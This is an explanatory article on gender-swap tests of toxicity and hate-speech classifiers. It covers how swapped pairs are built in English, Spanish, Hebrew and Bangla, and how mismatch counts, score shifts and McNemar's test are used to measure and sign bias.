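# Gender-swap tests of toxicity and hate-speech classifiers, and what mismatch counts show about bias

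## Why classifiers are tested by swapping gender

A gender-swap test checks whether a program that labels text gives a different label when the people in the text change gender. The tester replaces gendered words and names with counterparts of another gender and runs both versions through the program. Joy, Mahy and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Extrinsic Gender Bias for Bangla Classification Tasks*, ran such tests on programs for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. They tested a toxicity classifier on a comment that they translate as "That's why the husband changed after a few days", and it labelled the comment neutral. When they changed only "husband" to "wife", the classifier labelled it toxic.

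The edit is a gender swap, the two texts together are a swapped pair, and a pair that receives two different labels is a mismatch. Researchers often count the mismatches and report the total as the amount of gender bias in the program. How well the total measures gender bias depends on several assumptions. For the comment about the husband, for example, somebody has to decide whether the remark is offensive at all, and whether it is equally offensive about a wife.

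### From text to label

Programs of this kind are text classifiers. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, describe classification as sorting data into labelled categories. To sort a comment, a classifier usually first gives it a score, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely it is to belong to a category such as "toxic". It then labels the comment "toxic" if the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the classifier. With three or more categories, the classifier usually gives the comment a score for each and applies the label with the highest score.

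The threshold matters a good deal for what a swap test finds. Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google opened to outside developers in 2017, at first gave the sentence "I am a lesbian" a score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2, according to a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. With a threshold of 0.5, the first sentence is toxic and the second is not. Raise the threshold to 0.6 and both pass, although the difference of 0.31 between the scores is still there. (The two sentences differ in sexual orientation as well as gender, so they are not a clean gender swap, but the arithmetic is the same.)

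Joy and colleagues tested classifiers for four labelling tasks. Sentiment analysis asks whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude, and some systems add a neutral label. Sarcasm detection asks whether the writer means something other than what the words literally say, often the opposite. Google's researchers defined a toxic comment for their human raters as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender, and it can do so in polite language. An insult about a stranger's spelling may be toxic without being hate speech. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, note that researchers treat sexism as a subset of hate speech, so gender is part of the label's definition as well as the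 text.

Toxicity and hate-speech labels are used most directly in moderation, which means deciding which posts a website shows, hides or removes. The Sociable's *Google’s new Perspective API can help you not sound like a jerk* reported that when Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, appeared, publishers could use its scores to warn commenters as they wrote, help moderators, or sort comments for readers. The New York Times announced in June 2017 that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of that year. By 2021, Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, and YouTube and Facebook had built their own classifiers.

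### How a gender word can tip the label

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts it so that its scores match those labels as closely as possible, but does not distinguish the words that make a comment toxic from words that merely appear in toxic comments.

The usual starting point for this subject is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers looked for the cause in the training data and found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

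In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, those two figures imply that somewhat more than half of all comments containing "gay" were toxic, against about one in ten comments in general. A classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore be right more often than wrong, and the training data had too few friendly uses of the word to correct this tendency.

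To compare a classifier's mistakes across identity terms, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates such as "I hate all [group]" and "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" with about fifty terms, including "male" and "female". This gave 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic by design. They then added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms, and retrained the classifier. The differences between terms in false alarms (harmless sentences labeled toxic) fell by about 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce them, which is the best evidence in the paper that the balance of the training examples caused the false alarms.

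Gender words can gain weight in the same way. If the training data contain more insulting comments about wives than about husbands, the word "wife" will push a score up, and so can a first name that appears mostly in angry posts. Raters may also add their own bias. *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList* (Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli, 2021) cites findings by Sap and colleagues that annotators were more likely to mark messages in African American English as abusive. A classifier trained on such labels would reproduce the pattern. One pair is not enough to tell whether anything like this affected the label on the Bangla comment, because some other small change of wording might have changed it too.

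The effect of a skewed score depends on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, which is a property of the classifier, from unfairness, which concerns the classifier's effects on people. For example, a classifier might score comments containing the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. A site that deletes everything above the threshold makes it harder to discuss any subject where the word comes up naturally. A site that holds all comments for human review, and reviews the highest scores first, will publish the comments containing the word sooner, so people who didn't use it wait longer. If that site publishes comments in batches, the skewed scores may not affect commenters at all.

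Classifiers also make the opposite error and miss abuse. Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli examined two classifiers built on the language model BERT, and both did very poorly on implicit stereotypes and on expressions of hate towards minorities. A mismatch does not show which kind of error occurred, and either kind adds one to the count. If the Bangla comment is harmless, the classifier wrongly flagged the version about the wife, but if it is an insult, the classifier missed it in the version about the husband.

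### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The gender swap is based on counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ask how a classifier's prediction would change if the text referred to a different group. The classifier is counterfactually fair if its predictions barely change. Their toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

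Kusner and colleagues had worked out a more demanding version in 2017. It requires a causal model of what else would have been different had the person belonged to another group. Such a model is hard to specify for a human life, and some social scientists doubt that it makes sense for race at all. Garg and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing only the words in the text. This narrows the test to how a classifier treats the groups a text mentions, not the person who wrote it. For a moderation system, that is often the only test possible, because testers seldom know who wrote the text.

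In the older approach, a tester collects texts about women and texts about men, finds the correct label for each, and checks whether the classifier makes more mistakes on one set than on the other. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass either this test or the gender-swap test and completely fail the other. Suppose a collection mentions wives only in comments about weddings and husbands only in comments about football. A classifier that labels every comment correctly has no difference in error rates, but it may well change its labels when the words are swapped, because the collection contains no football comments about wives. A classifier that ignores gender words gives both versions of every pair the same label, so it produces no mismatches. It may still be bad at labeling wedding comments, and in this collection all of those mistakes would be on texts about wives.

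Swap tests are also more practical than comparing error rates, which requires the correct label for every text and usually means paying people to read them. A swap test needs no labels, provided that the correct label is the same for both versions of a text. This assumption is called label invariance, and the interpretation of mismatch counts depends almost entirely on it. Garg and colleagues themselves warned that it fails for some texts.

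The first gender-swap tests came out in 2018, at about the same time as the work on identity terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested two hundred sentiment systems for gender and race bias. Rudinger and colleagues, and separately Zhao and colleagues, tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Park, Shin and Fung swapped gender in training data to reduce bias. In 2021 Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli defined an abuse classifier as unfair if its prediction changes according to the identities in the text, which is what a swap tests. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that most recognised only two genders and dealt with English or a few other well-resourced languages. The Bangla tests add another language, but they also swap only between male and female.

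### What moderation systems use in 2026

Perspective is in its last month. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from the closure for research that relies on such services for measurement. From January, outsiders will be unable to repeat a published gender-swap test on Perspective itself.

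The large platforms are moving from purpose-built classifiers to large language models, the general systems behind chatbots. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had for years used both AI and human moderators from outside firms to detect abusive posts. It was now testing tools built on large language models and reducing its use of outside firms, according to the same report. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta was speeding up the change and would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year.

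How well AI moderation works is disputed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI systems take down posts they should not and have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both could be true, since an average can improve while results for particular languages or subjects get worse. An average also doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes fall evenly on posts about women and posts about men.

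A language model can moderate a post by reading it alongside a written policy and answering with a label, sometimes without any score that an outsider could inspect. The swap test still works because it needs only two texts and two labels, but it now tests the instructions as well as the model. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) compares 17 language models on "female" and "not female" categories under four prompts. On the study's own scale, the mismatch figure for the model o1 was 4.967 with the first prompt and 0.941 with the third, so a single figure for such a model should be reported with the prompt that produced it.

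Such testing is still far from routine. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 studies of hate-speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier ones. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists inherent bias among the known risks of language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), it asked the public to recommend ways to test and audit these models.

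## Making the swapped version of a text

The Bangla comment about the husband needed only one word changed, but most texts need more. A tester can write sentences with a gap for the person, use a word list to swap gendered words in real comments, replace names, or have a language model rewrite the text. Several of these methods come from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of texts to a model's training data. A badly swapped sentence is only one poor example among many thousands in training data, but in a test it can cause a mismatch that has nothing to do with gender.

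### Template sentences

The simplest way is to write both versions at once from a template. "My [person] never listens" gives "My husband never listens" and "My wife never listens", and also works for brothers, sisters and bosses. Only the person changes, the grammar stays correct, and whoever writes the template knows the correct label. A few templates produce a large test. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad built to test sentiment systems, has 8,640 sentences, according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019).

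Unlike template sentences, real comments are rambling and misspelled, and they refer to things outside the text. Sun and colleagues reply to this objection that if humans can avoid gender-biased mistakes on artificial sentences, machines should too. That is a reasonable standard for the classifier, but it doesn't make the measurement stable. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reports that the measured bias changed when researchers reworded templates from earlier studies by hand, keeping the meaning.

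*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific fault. The researchers filled templates such as "I'm sick of the [race] stereotypes" with terms for six racial groups and had language models label the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they computed how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence negative, and subtracted the average over all groups to get a gap. If the error rate is 12% for one group and the average is 8%, the gap is 4 percentage points. They computed a second gap the same way for sentences wrongly labelled positive.

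On the first of three sets of templates, most of the models trained for the task labelled sentences about White people negative too often and positive too rarely. On a second set, made from job descriptions, many models did not apply negative labels too often, but all were less likely to mistake a neutral sentence about White people for a positive one. Models given only a prompt, without extra training, behaved much like the trained ones.

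Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute this gap to markedness rather than to a real bias against White people. Writers tend to state a characteristic only when it departs from what readers will assume. American texts usually call a male chief executive a "CEO" and a woman a "female CEO", and they seldom say that somebody is White. A template that does say so produces an unusual sentence, and the models may make more mistakes on it. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require training a language model from scratch on text that marks every group equally often. Another possibility is that writers who specify that a person is White are often writing about racial conflict, which gives the phrase a negative tone. Under either explanation, the gap is weak evidence of how the models treat ordinary text about White people, which rarely contains the word "White".

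The main experiments concern race, but an appendix repeats the prompted ones with gender templates. Sentences about men showed the same pattern, though it was statistically significant somewhat less often. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), also cites a similar result for toxicity, in which the language model Gopher labelled texts about "White" people toxic more often than texts about most other groups. Gender-swap tests should therefore use adjectives with caution, because changing "female lawyer" to "male lawyer" changes the gender and also turns a common phrase into a rare one. Pairs such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife" should be less affected, because both words are common.

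### Word lists

A program can swap gender in real comments by replacing each word found in a list of pairs with its counterpart. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early list of 124 pairs by Lu and colleagues, which turns "the woman cleaned the kitchen" into "the man cleaned the kitchen".

"Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a word list with a single entry for "her" will get some swaps wrong. In "her teacher was proud of her", the first "her" is a possessive and the second an object, so the correct swap is "his teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues solved this with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that identifies the grammatical role of each word. The same problem arises with "his", which can become "her" or "hers".

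Grammar does not help when a word has several meanings. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran a widely used word list on a collection of short biographies. A woman with a bachelor's and a master's degree became a man who "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Other words have a counterpart on paper that hardly anybody uses. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to the pair "manager" and "manageress", since "manager" now covers both, and point out that "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no counterpart at all. A program that swaps only the pronoun in "she gave birth" produces "he gave birth", which a classifier may find odd for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Insults are a particular problem for toxicity tests, because many sexist slurs have no male equivalent of the same force. (Whether the correct label survives such a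 swap is a separate question, which comes up later.)

A word list can also be too short. In another biography that Tokpo and Calders quote, Laura "discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself" a programming language. The program changed "Laura" to "Anthony" and "her" to "his" but left "herself" unchanged because it was not on the list. Joy and colleagues' Bangla pairs also started from a dictionary and needed corrections.

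In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) checked 500 sentences that they had swapped with a word list and found errors in 22 (4.4%). Most were pronouns that no longer matched a name. For example, the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia became "she", but the first name stayed the same. That error rate may be tolerable in training data, which they were making, but it is more worrying in a test. If a classifier's mismatch rate is 5%, faulty pairs could account for much of it, provided the classifier reacts to the faults.

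When a text mentions both a man and a woman, the tester has to decide whose gender to swap, which a better word list can't settle. Swapping every gendered word in "He shouted at his wife" gives "She shouted at her husband", so the man and the woman exchange roles. If the label changes, the classifier may be reacting to the gender of the person shouting or of the person being shouted at. Neither sentence is obviously the "male version" for a directional count, either. Swapping only one person's gender separates these effects, but it may turn a marriage between a man and a woman into one between two men or two women, and the classifier may react to that instead. A tester can make every combination of genders, which means four versions for two people and eight for three, or restrict the test to texts about a single person. The second option takes less work but leaves out most comments about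 couples, which probably include some of the more interesting cases.

### Languages in which other words must agree

A word list does much worse in Spanish, because articles and adjectives take the gender of the noun they go with. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give the example "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto", meaning "The German engineer is very skilled". For a female engineer it becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Four of the six words change, whereas the English sentence stays exactly as it was. If a program changes only the noun, it leaves an article and two adjectives that no longer agree with it, and a mismatch may simply reflect the broken grammar. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well. (Bangla is easier in this respect, since its pronouns and verbs do not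 change with gender.)

Zmigrod and colleagues repair the agreement in four steps. Their program first analyses the sentence, recording the basic form and grammatical features of each word and which words depend on which. It then changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change with it, and finally writes those words in their new forms. The third step uses a probability model in which the score of a possible set of genders for the sentence is a product over its words:

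score = ∏ φ(word's gender) × ψ(word's gender, gender of the word it depends on)

The factor φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its original gender and 1 if it changes, which favors leaving words unchanged. The factor ψ is high when two linked words agree in the way such words normally do, a pattern the model learns from annotated sentences. Once "ingeniero" has become "ingeniera", the lower ψ from keeping "experto" masculine outweighs the higher φ, so the program changes it to "experta".

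The researchers compared the program's output with 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Apart from the noun itself, the program produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures overstate its accuracy because they include words that did not need to change. Of the genders that had to change, the simpler version of the program changed 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. The program had particular difficulty with "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it could not tell that the engineer and the writer are the same person, so it might change one and not the other.

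Even when the swapped text is repaired perfectly, a Spanish pair can differ in four words where the English pair differs in one or none. For a classifier that is sensitive to wording in general, the Spanish pair has more differences that could change its output. Mismatch rates are therefore hard to compare directly between languages.

### Names

Swapping only the pronoun in "Tom is useless, he never answers" gives "Tom is useless, she never answers", where the pronoun no longer matches the name. Lu and colleagues avoided this by not swapping words that referred to a named person, but in a test that rule would exclude most comments about named people. Another solution is to replace names with codes. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2", which is consistent but doesn't resemble the text a moderation system has to classify.

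Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead paired first names with each other, using US Social Security Administration records of how many boys and girls born since 1879 received each name. They plotted each name by its two counts and used a standard algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, for the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. This accounted for both how common a name is and how strongly it signals gender. Frequency alone could pair "Taylor", which both boys and girls have, with the almost entirely male "John", while gender alone could pair the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil". A separate program identified names in the text to distinguish "Rose" the person from "rose" the flower.

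They developed the method to reduce bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them. When they swapped names as well as ordinary gendered words, previously gender-biased words clustered much less clearly by gender, with an average reduction of 49%. No other method in their comparison had this effect, which suggests that first names carry much gender information that a word list misses.

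Changing "Fatima" to "Kevin" changes the apparent religion and ethnicity along with the gender, and a toxicity classifier may well respond to those changes too. Gupta and colleagues changed race in a text by swapping names typical of one American group for names typical of another, such as the surname "Vazquez" for "Banks". Hall Maudslay and colleagues match names by total counts, not years of birth, so a swap can also change the apparent age by pairing a name from the 1920s with one from the 1990s. Names also differ by social class, which national birth records do not show directly.

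A tester can reduce these differences by pairing names from the same community and generation, and by using several names for each text so that the result does not depend on any single name. Choosing the names takes local knowledge, because an American list is of little use for comments from Dhaka or Madrid, and official records leave out nicknames, which are common in online arguments.

### Generators and language models

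A model can also learn to rewrite the whole sentence. Tokpo and Calders had no correct pairs to train such a model on, so they created some by swapping words from a list and correcting the output. One language model flagged words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" in "Spinster of Accountancy", a second replaced them, and a classifier discarded texts whose gender had not changed. They then trained a generator on the remaining pairs, with another component that penalised it for keeping the original gender.

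On comments from a toxicity dataset, the gain in completeness was small. According to a gender classifier, the generator changed the gender in 76.3% of cases, against 75.7% for a word list with names. Its text was also more fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. But the rewritten comments had a lower perplexity (92.8) than even the human originals (100.8). Tokpo and Calders attribute the originals' high perplexity to typing and grammar mistakes, so the generator was probably correcting some of them. Such corrections may be welcome in training data, but in a test they make the two versions differ in spelling and style as well as gender.

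General language models need no such training, only an instruction. The most detailed comparison of methods for toxicity is by Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*. They tried to remove references to Islam, Judaism, transgender people or sexual orientation from comments, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". They did not test swaps between male and female, but their results are still useful here because editing the text poses much the same difficulties.

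The comments came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments from 2015 to 2017. The researchers chose comments of 10 to 45 words that at most 10% of the original raters had found toxic. They left out toxic comments because many were toxic only due to a slur, and removing the slur would change the correct label. Google's language model LaMDA then produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Automatic filters discarded rewrites that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and human raters judged the best one left. A rewrite counted as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label as the original and scored at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning.

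Fryer and colleagues compared LaMDA with two word-list methods and with Polyjuice, an earlier generator, on 200 comments about Islam. They then ran the good pairs through Perspective and measured how much the scores shifted.

| Method | Share of good rewrites | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing keywords from a list | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewriting with LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |
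| Deleting keywords | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Polyjuice | 10.5% | too few good pairs |

The word list did much better than LaMDA on this topic, partly because words for Islam have close Christian counterparts. On the other three topics the two methods did about equally well, with roughly half or fewer of their rewrites being good, although the researchers tried the list on only 20 comments per topic. Markedness was again part of the problem. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" leaves a text that is still about transgender issues, since hardly anybody uses the second phrase in other contexts. LaMDA's figures also understate what it could do, because in about half of the cases where its top-ranked rewrite failed, a lower-ranked one was plausible. Newer language models would probably do better still.

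The score changes are harder to interpret than the success rates, because each method produced good pairs for a different set of comments. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may have scored any mention of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, replacing Islam with Christianity would change the score very little, while removing the mention of religion would lower it more.

A free rewrite can change more than gender, as one of their examples shows. The original comment argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women do not wear them. LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes, the skullcaps that Jewish men wear, and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". The result is fluent and sensible, and a word list would be unlikely to produce it. But it changes both religion and gender, so either could cause a shift in score.

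Error can also come from the labelling itself. When a language model assigns the labels, it may choose its words partly at random, so the same text can get different labels on two runs. *Compared to What?* (2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 that remove this noise by using the same random draws for both versions of a text, though this does not correct a faulty pair.

### A gender-neutral third version

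The possible explanation for Perspective's scores on religion could also apply to gender. Suppose a classifier adds the same small amount to the toxicity score of any comment containing the word "husband" or "wife". Swapping the two words would not change the score, but replacing either with "spouse" would lower it.

A neutral version also helps to show which gendered word is changing the score, which the swapped pair alone cannot show. If a comment scores 0.6 about a wife, 0.3 about a husband and 0.3 about a spouse, the word "wife" is apparently raising the score. If the spouse version scores 0.6 instead, it is more likely that "husband" is lowering it. Rudinger and colleagues used male, female and neutral versions in their 2018 pronoun tests.

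Neutral wording can also distort a text. "Spouse" is more formal than "wife", and "they" can sound as if the comment were about several people. In Spanish, a neutral version may require rebuilding the sentence. Kohankhaki and colleagues, who suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", warn that text without a label represents a mixture of groups rather than a single one. A language model may well treat a comment about "a CEO" much like a comment about a man. Testing comments about non-binary people requires text that makes the person's gender clear, which neither neutral wording nor word lists built from male and female pairs provide.

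### Checking the pairs

Whatever the method, someone who knows the language well should read at least a sample of the pairs. After practice rounds on 50 to 100 examples, Fryer and colleagues had at least two people rate each rewrite and a third settle disagreements. They noted that all three raters were white citizens of Western countries, which could have affected what the raters saw as neutral.

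The swapped text should be grammatical, which rules out "El ingeniera" and "his teacher was proud of his". It should also be natural, meaning that someone might plausibly have written it. "Male lawyer" is a milder failure of this kind than "Mistresses of Accountancy". Finally, the swap should be complete, with no trace of the old gender left in a reflexive pronoun, a name or an adjective late in the sentence. A program can search only for leftover words on its own list, so a reader is needed to notice any others.

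Discarding the pairs that fail leaves a test made up mostly of simple sentences. In the comparison by Fryer and colleagues, the comments from which keywords could simply be deleted were also easier for the other methods. The word list succeeded on 98.5% of them, against 84.5% overall. Reports of such a test should therefore include the number of pairs dropped.

The last requirement is that only gender changes. A reader can catch some other changes, such as a new name that suggests a different religion or spelling that a generator has corrected. But as *Compared to What?* points out, tests with paired texts tacitly assume that any difference in the output comes from the demographic attribute, and reading the pairs cannot establish that. "Husband" and "wife" also differ in length, frequency and the phrases they usually appear in, and a classifier may respond to any of these. To check whether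 such differences matter, a tester has to make other small edits that leave gender unchanged and measure how often they change the label.

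## Counting mismatches and testing their direction

With a set of checked pairs, the basic count is simple. Let x be the original text, x′ the swapped text and y(x) the label that the classifier gives to x. For N pairs:

mismatch count M = number of pairs with y(x) ≠ y(x′)

mismatch rate = M / N

TensorFlow calls this the "flip rate". In the 2024 version of their paper, *Gender Bias Mitigation for Bangla Classification Tasks*, Joy, Mahy and colleagues multiply the rate by 100 and call it the "bias percentage".

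### Score shifts and thresholds

If the classifier gives scores, the label depends on the score f(x) and the threshold t:

y(x) = toxic if f(x) ≥ t, otherwise not toxic

The score shift is f(x′) − f(x), and it can be large without changing the label. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A comment that scores 0.48 when it mentions a husband and 0.52 when it mentions a wife is a mismatch, with a shift of 0.04. A comment that goes from 0.55 to 0.95 is labeled toxic in both versions, so it isn't a mismatch, although its shift is ten times as large. On a site that reviews the highest scores first, the larger shift would probably matter more.

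Changing the threshold changes which pairs count. The scores in this table are invented, and every original is about a man.

| Male version | Female version | Score shift | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.04 | same label | mismatch | same label |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | +0.40 | same label | same label | mismatch |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 | mismatch | same label | same label |
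| 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.06 | same label | same label | mismatch |
| **Mismatches** | | | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The thresholds 0.3 and 0.5 give the same count from different pairs. A pair is a mismatch only when the threshold falls between its two scores, so a pair with a shift of 0.40 is a mismatch at 40% of the thresholds from 0 to 1. The mismatch rate averaged over all these thresholds therefore equals the average size of the score shift. For the four pairs above, both are 0.1875. The mismatch rate at a single threshold can be far above or below that average.

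The toxicity classifier of Garg and colleagues gave "Some people are Muslim" a score of 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.04. At the threshold of 0.5 that they used for labels, neither sentence is labeled toxic, so a mismatch count would miss the 0.42 difference between their scores.

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The toxicity scores shifted less in comments that already scored high (a correlation of −0.48). Presumably, strongly abusive comments score high whoever the target is, while a name can change the score of a milder comment more.

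Shifts can be averaged with or without their signs. Prabhakaran and colleagues kept the signs when they studied single names, and found that some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average while others lowered it by almost 0.02. But in a signed average, a shift of +0.3 in one pair cancels a shift of −0.3 in another. An average of absolute values shows how much the scores move but not in which direction, so it is best to report both averages.

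### The condition of Garg and colleagues

Garg and colleagues defined their fairness condition on scores instead of labels. A classifier satisfies counterfactual token fairness if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the set of versions a tester can make by swapping one identity word in x for another on a list, and ε is the largest shift the tester will accept. A text with no listed word has no such versions, so it can't violate the condition. Garg and colleagues also exclude versions that deserve a different label from the original, which brings back the assumption of label invariance.

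A classifier fails the strict condition if even one pair has a shift above ε. To compare classifiers, Garg and colleagues use a less absolute measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, which is the average size of the shift over all versions of a text, averaged again over all texts. The gap can hide a serious failure that the strict condition would catch. If one pair in a hundred shifts by 0.9 and the rest do not move, the gap is only 0.009.

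A classifier that satisfies the condition can still produce many mismatches. With ε at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, labels can change only for comments that score roughly between 0.45 and 0.55, but those could be a fifth of all comments on some websites. Score shifts are also hard to compare between classifiers, because two classifiers can rank every comment in the same order but spread their scores differently. Moderation systems usually act on the label, which is a good reason to keep counting mismatches as well.

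### Sorting mismatches by gender

Neither the mismatch rate nor the average size of the shift shows which gender receives the harsher label. For that, a tester needs the labels of the male and female versions in a two-by-two table:

| | Female version toxic | Female version not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Male version toxic** | a | b |
| **Male version not toxic** | c | d |

The four counts add up to N. The number of mismatches is b + c, where b is the number of pairs in which the male version received the harsher label and c is the number in which the female version did. The directional count is b and c given separately.

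Software usually stores the results as original and swapped texts, so testers can easily compare only those two groups. TensorFlow's tools, for example, count flips from non-toxic to toxic separately from flips from toxic to non-toxic, starting from the original. That split can hide a bias even when every mismatch goes against the same gender. Suppose a test finds 200 mismatches, half from originals about men and half from originals about women, and the classifier labels only the female version toxic in all of them. The label changes from non-toxic to toxic in the first half and from toxic to non-toxic in the second. The original-against-swapped split is therefore 100 to 100, while the male-against-female split is 0 to 200.

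The remedy is to record the gender of each original and reverse the order where necessary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does this for language models that answer surveys as invented people. After changing the gender in a person's profile, the researchers signed each difference in the answers by the direction of the swap, so that a positive number always meant a move towards women's answers.

Comparing the labels on original and swapped texts is still useful for checking the editing. If swapped texts receive harsher labels whichever gender the originals mentioned, the classifier may be reacting to clumsy wording introduced by the swap. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how programs interpret pronouns, made this check using accuracy on original and swapped texts and found no systematic difference.

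Pairs that mention both genders, like the one about the man shouting at his wife, have no clear male version, so they cannot go into the table. They can stay in the mismatch rate, but a report should list them separately and leave them out of the directional count. There may be many such pairs, because the hate-speech comments in the Bangla test contain 2.1 gender terms on average, although some of those terms will refer to the same person or to people of the same gender.

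With more than two versions of each text, a tester can instead compare the errors for each group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled with seven groups, including women but not men. They scored a wrong label as an error of 1 and a right label as 0. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for women. The average of these differences is the excess error for women. For the model Hy4 Preview, it was 8.3 percentage points on hateful sentences, so the model missed hatred of women more often than the same hatred of other groups. A directional count alone could not show this, because it does not use the correct labels.

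### Testing the split

Joy and colleagues found 528 mismatches in 7,057 pairs when they tested a Bangla toxicity classifier, a rate of 7.48%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion p gives a 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

or about 6.9% to 8.1%. This allows for the luck of which comments ended up in the collection, but not for faulty swaps. It also treats the pairs as independent, so it will be too narrow if many pairs come from the same original comment.

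If all 528 mismatches can be sorted by which version got the harsher label, they could split evenly, with 264 for the female version and 264 for the male version. They could also split unevenly, with 400 for the female version and 128 for the male version. The mismatch rate would be 7.48% either way.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired labels, distinguishes the two cases. It starts from the assumption that each mismatch is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin, and measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

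McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A split of 264 to 264 gives a statistic of 0. For 400 to 128, the statistic is (400 − 128)² / 528, or about 140. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 140 is overwhelming evidence of a direction. With 528 mismatches, a split of 287 to 241 would be enough to exceed 3.84. With fewer than about 25 mismatches, the approximation behind the 3.84 threshold is poor, and the tester should calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. For example, 10 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so that split is weak evidence of a direction.

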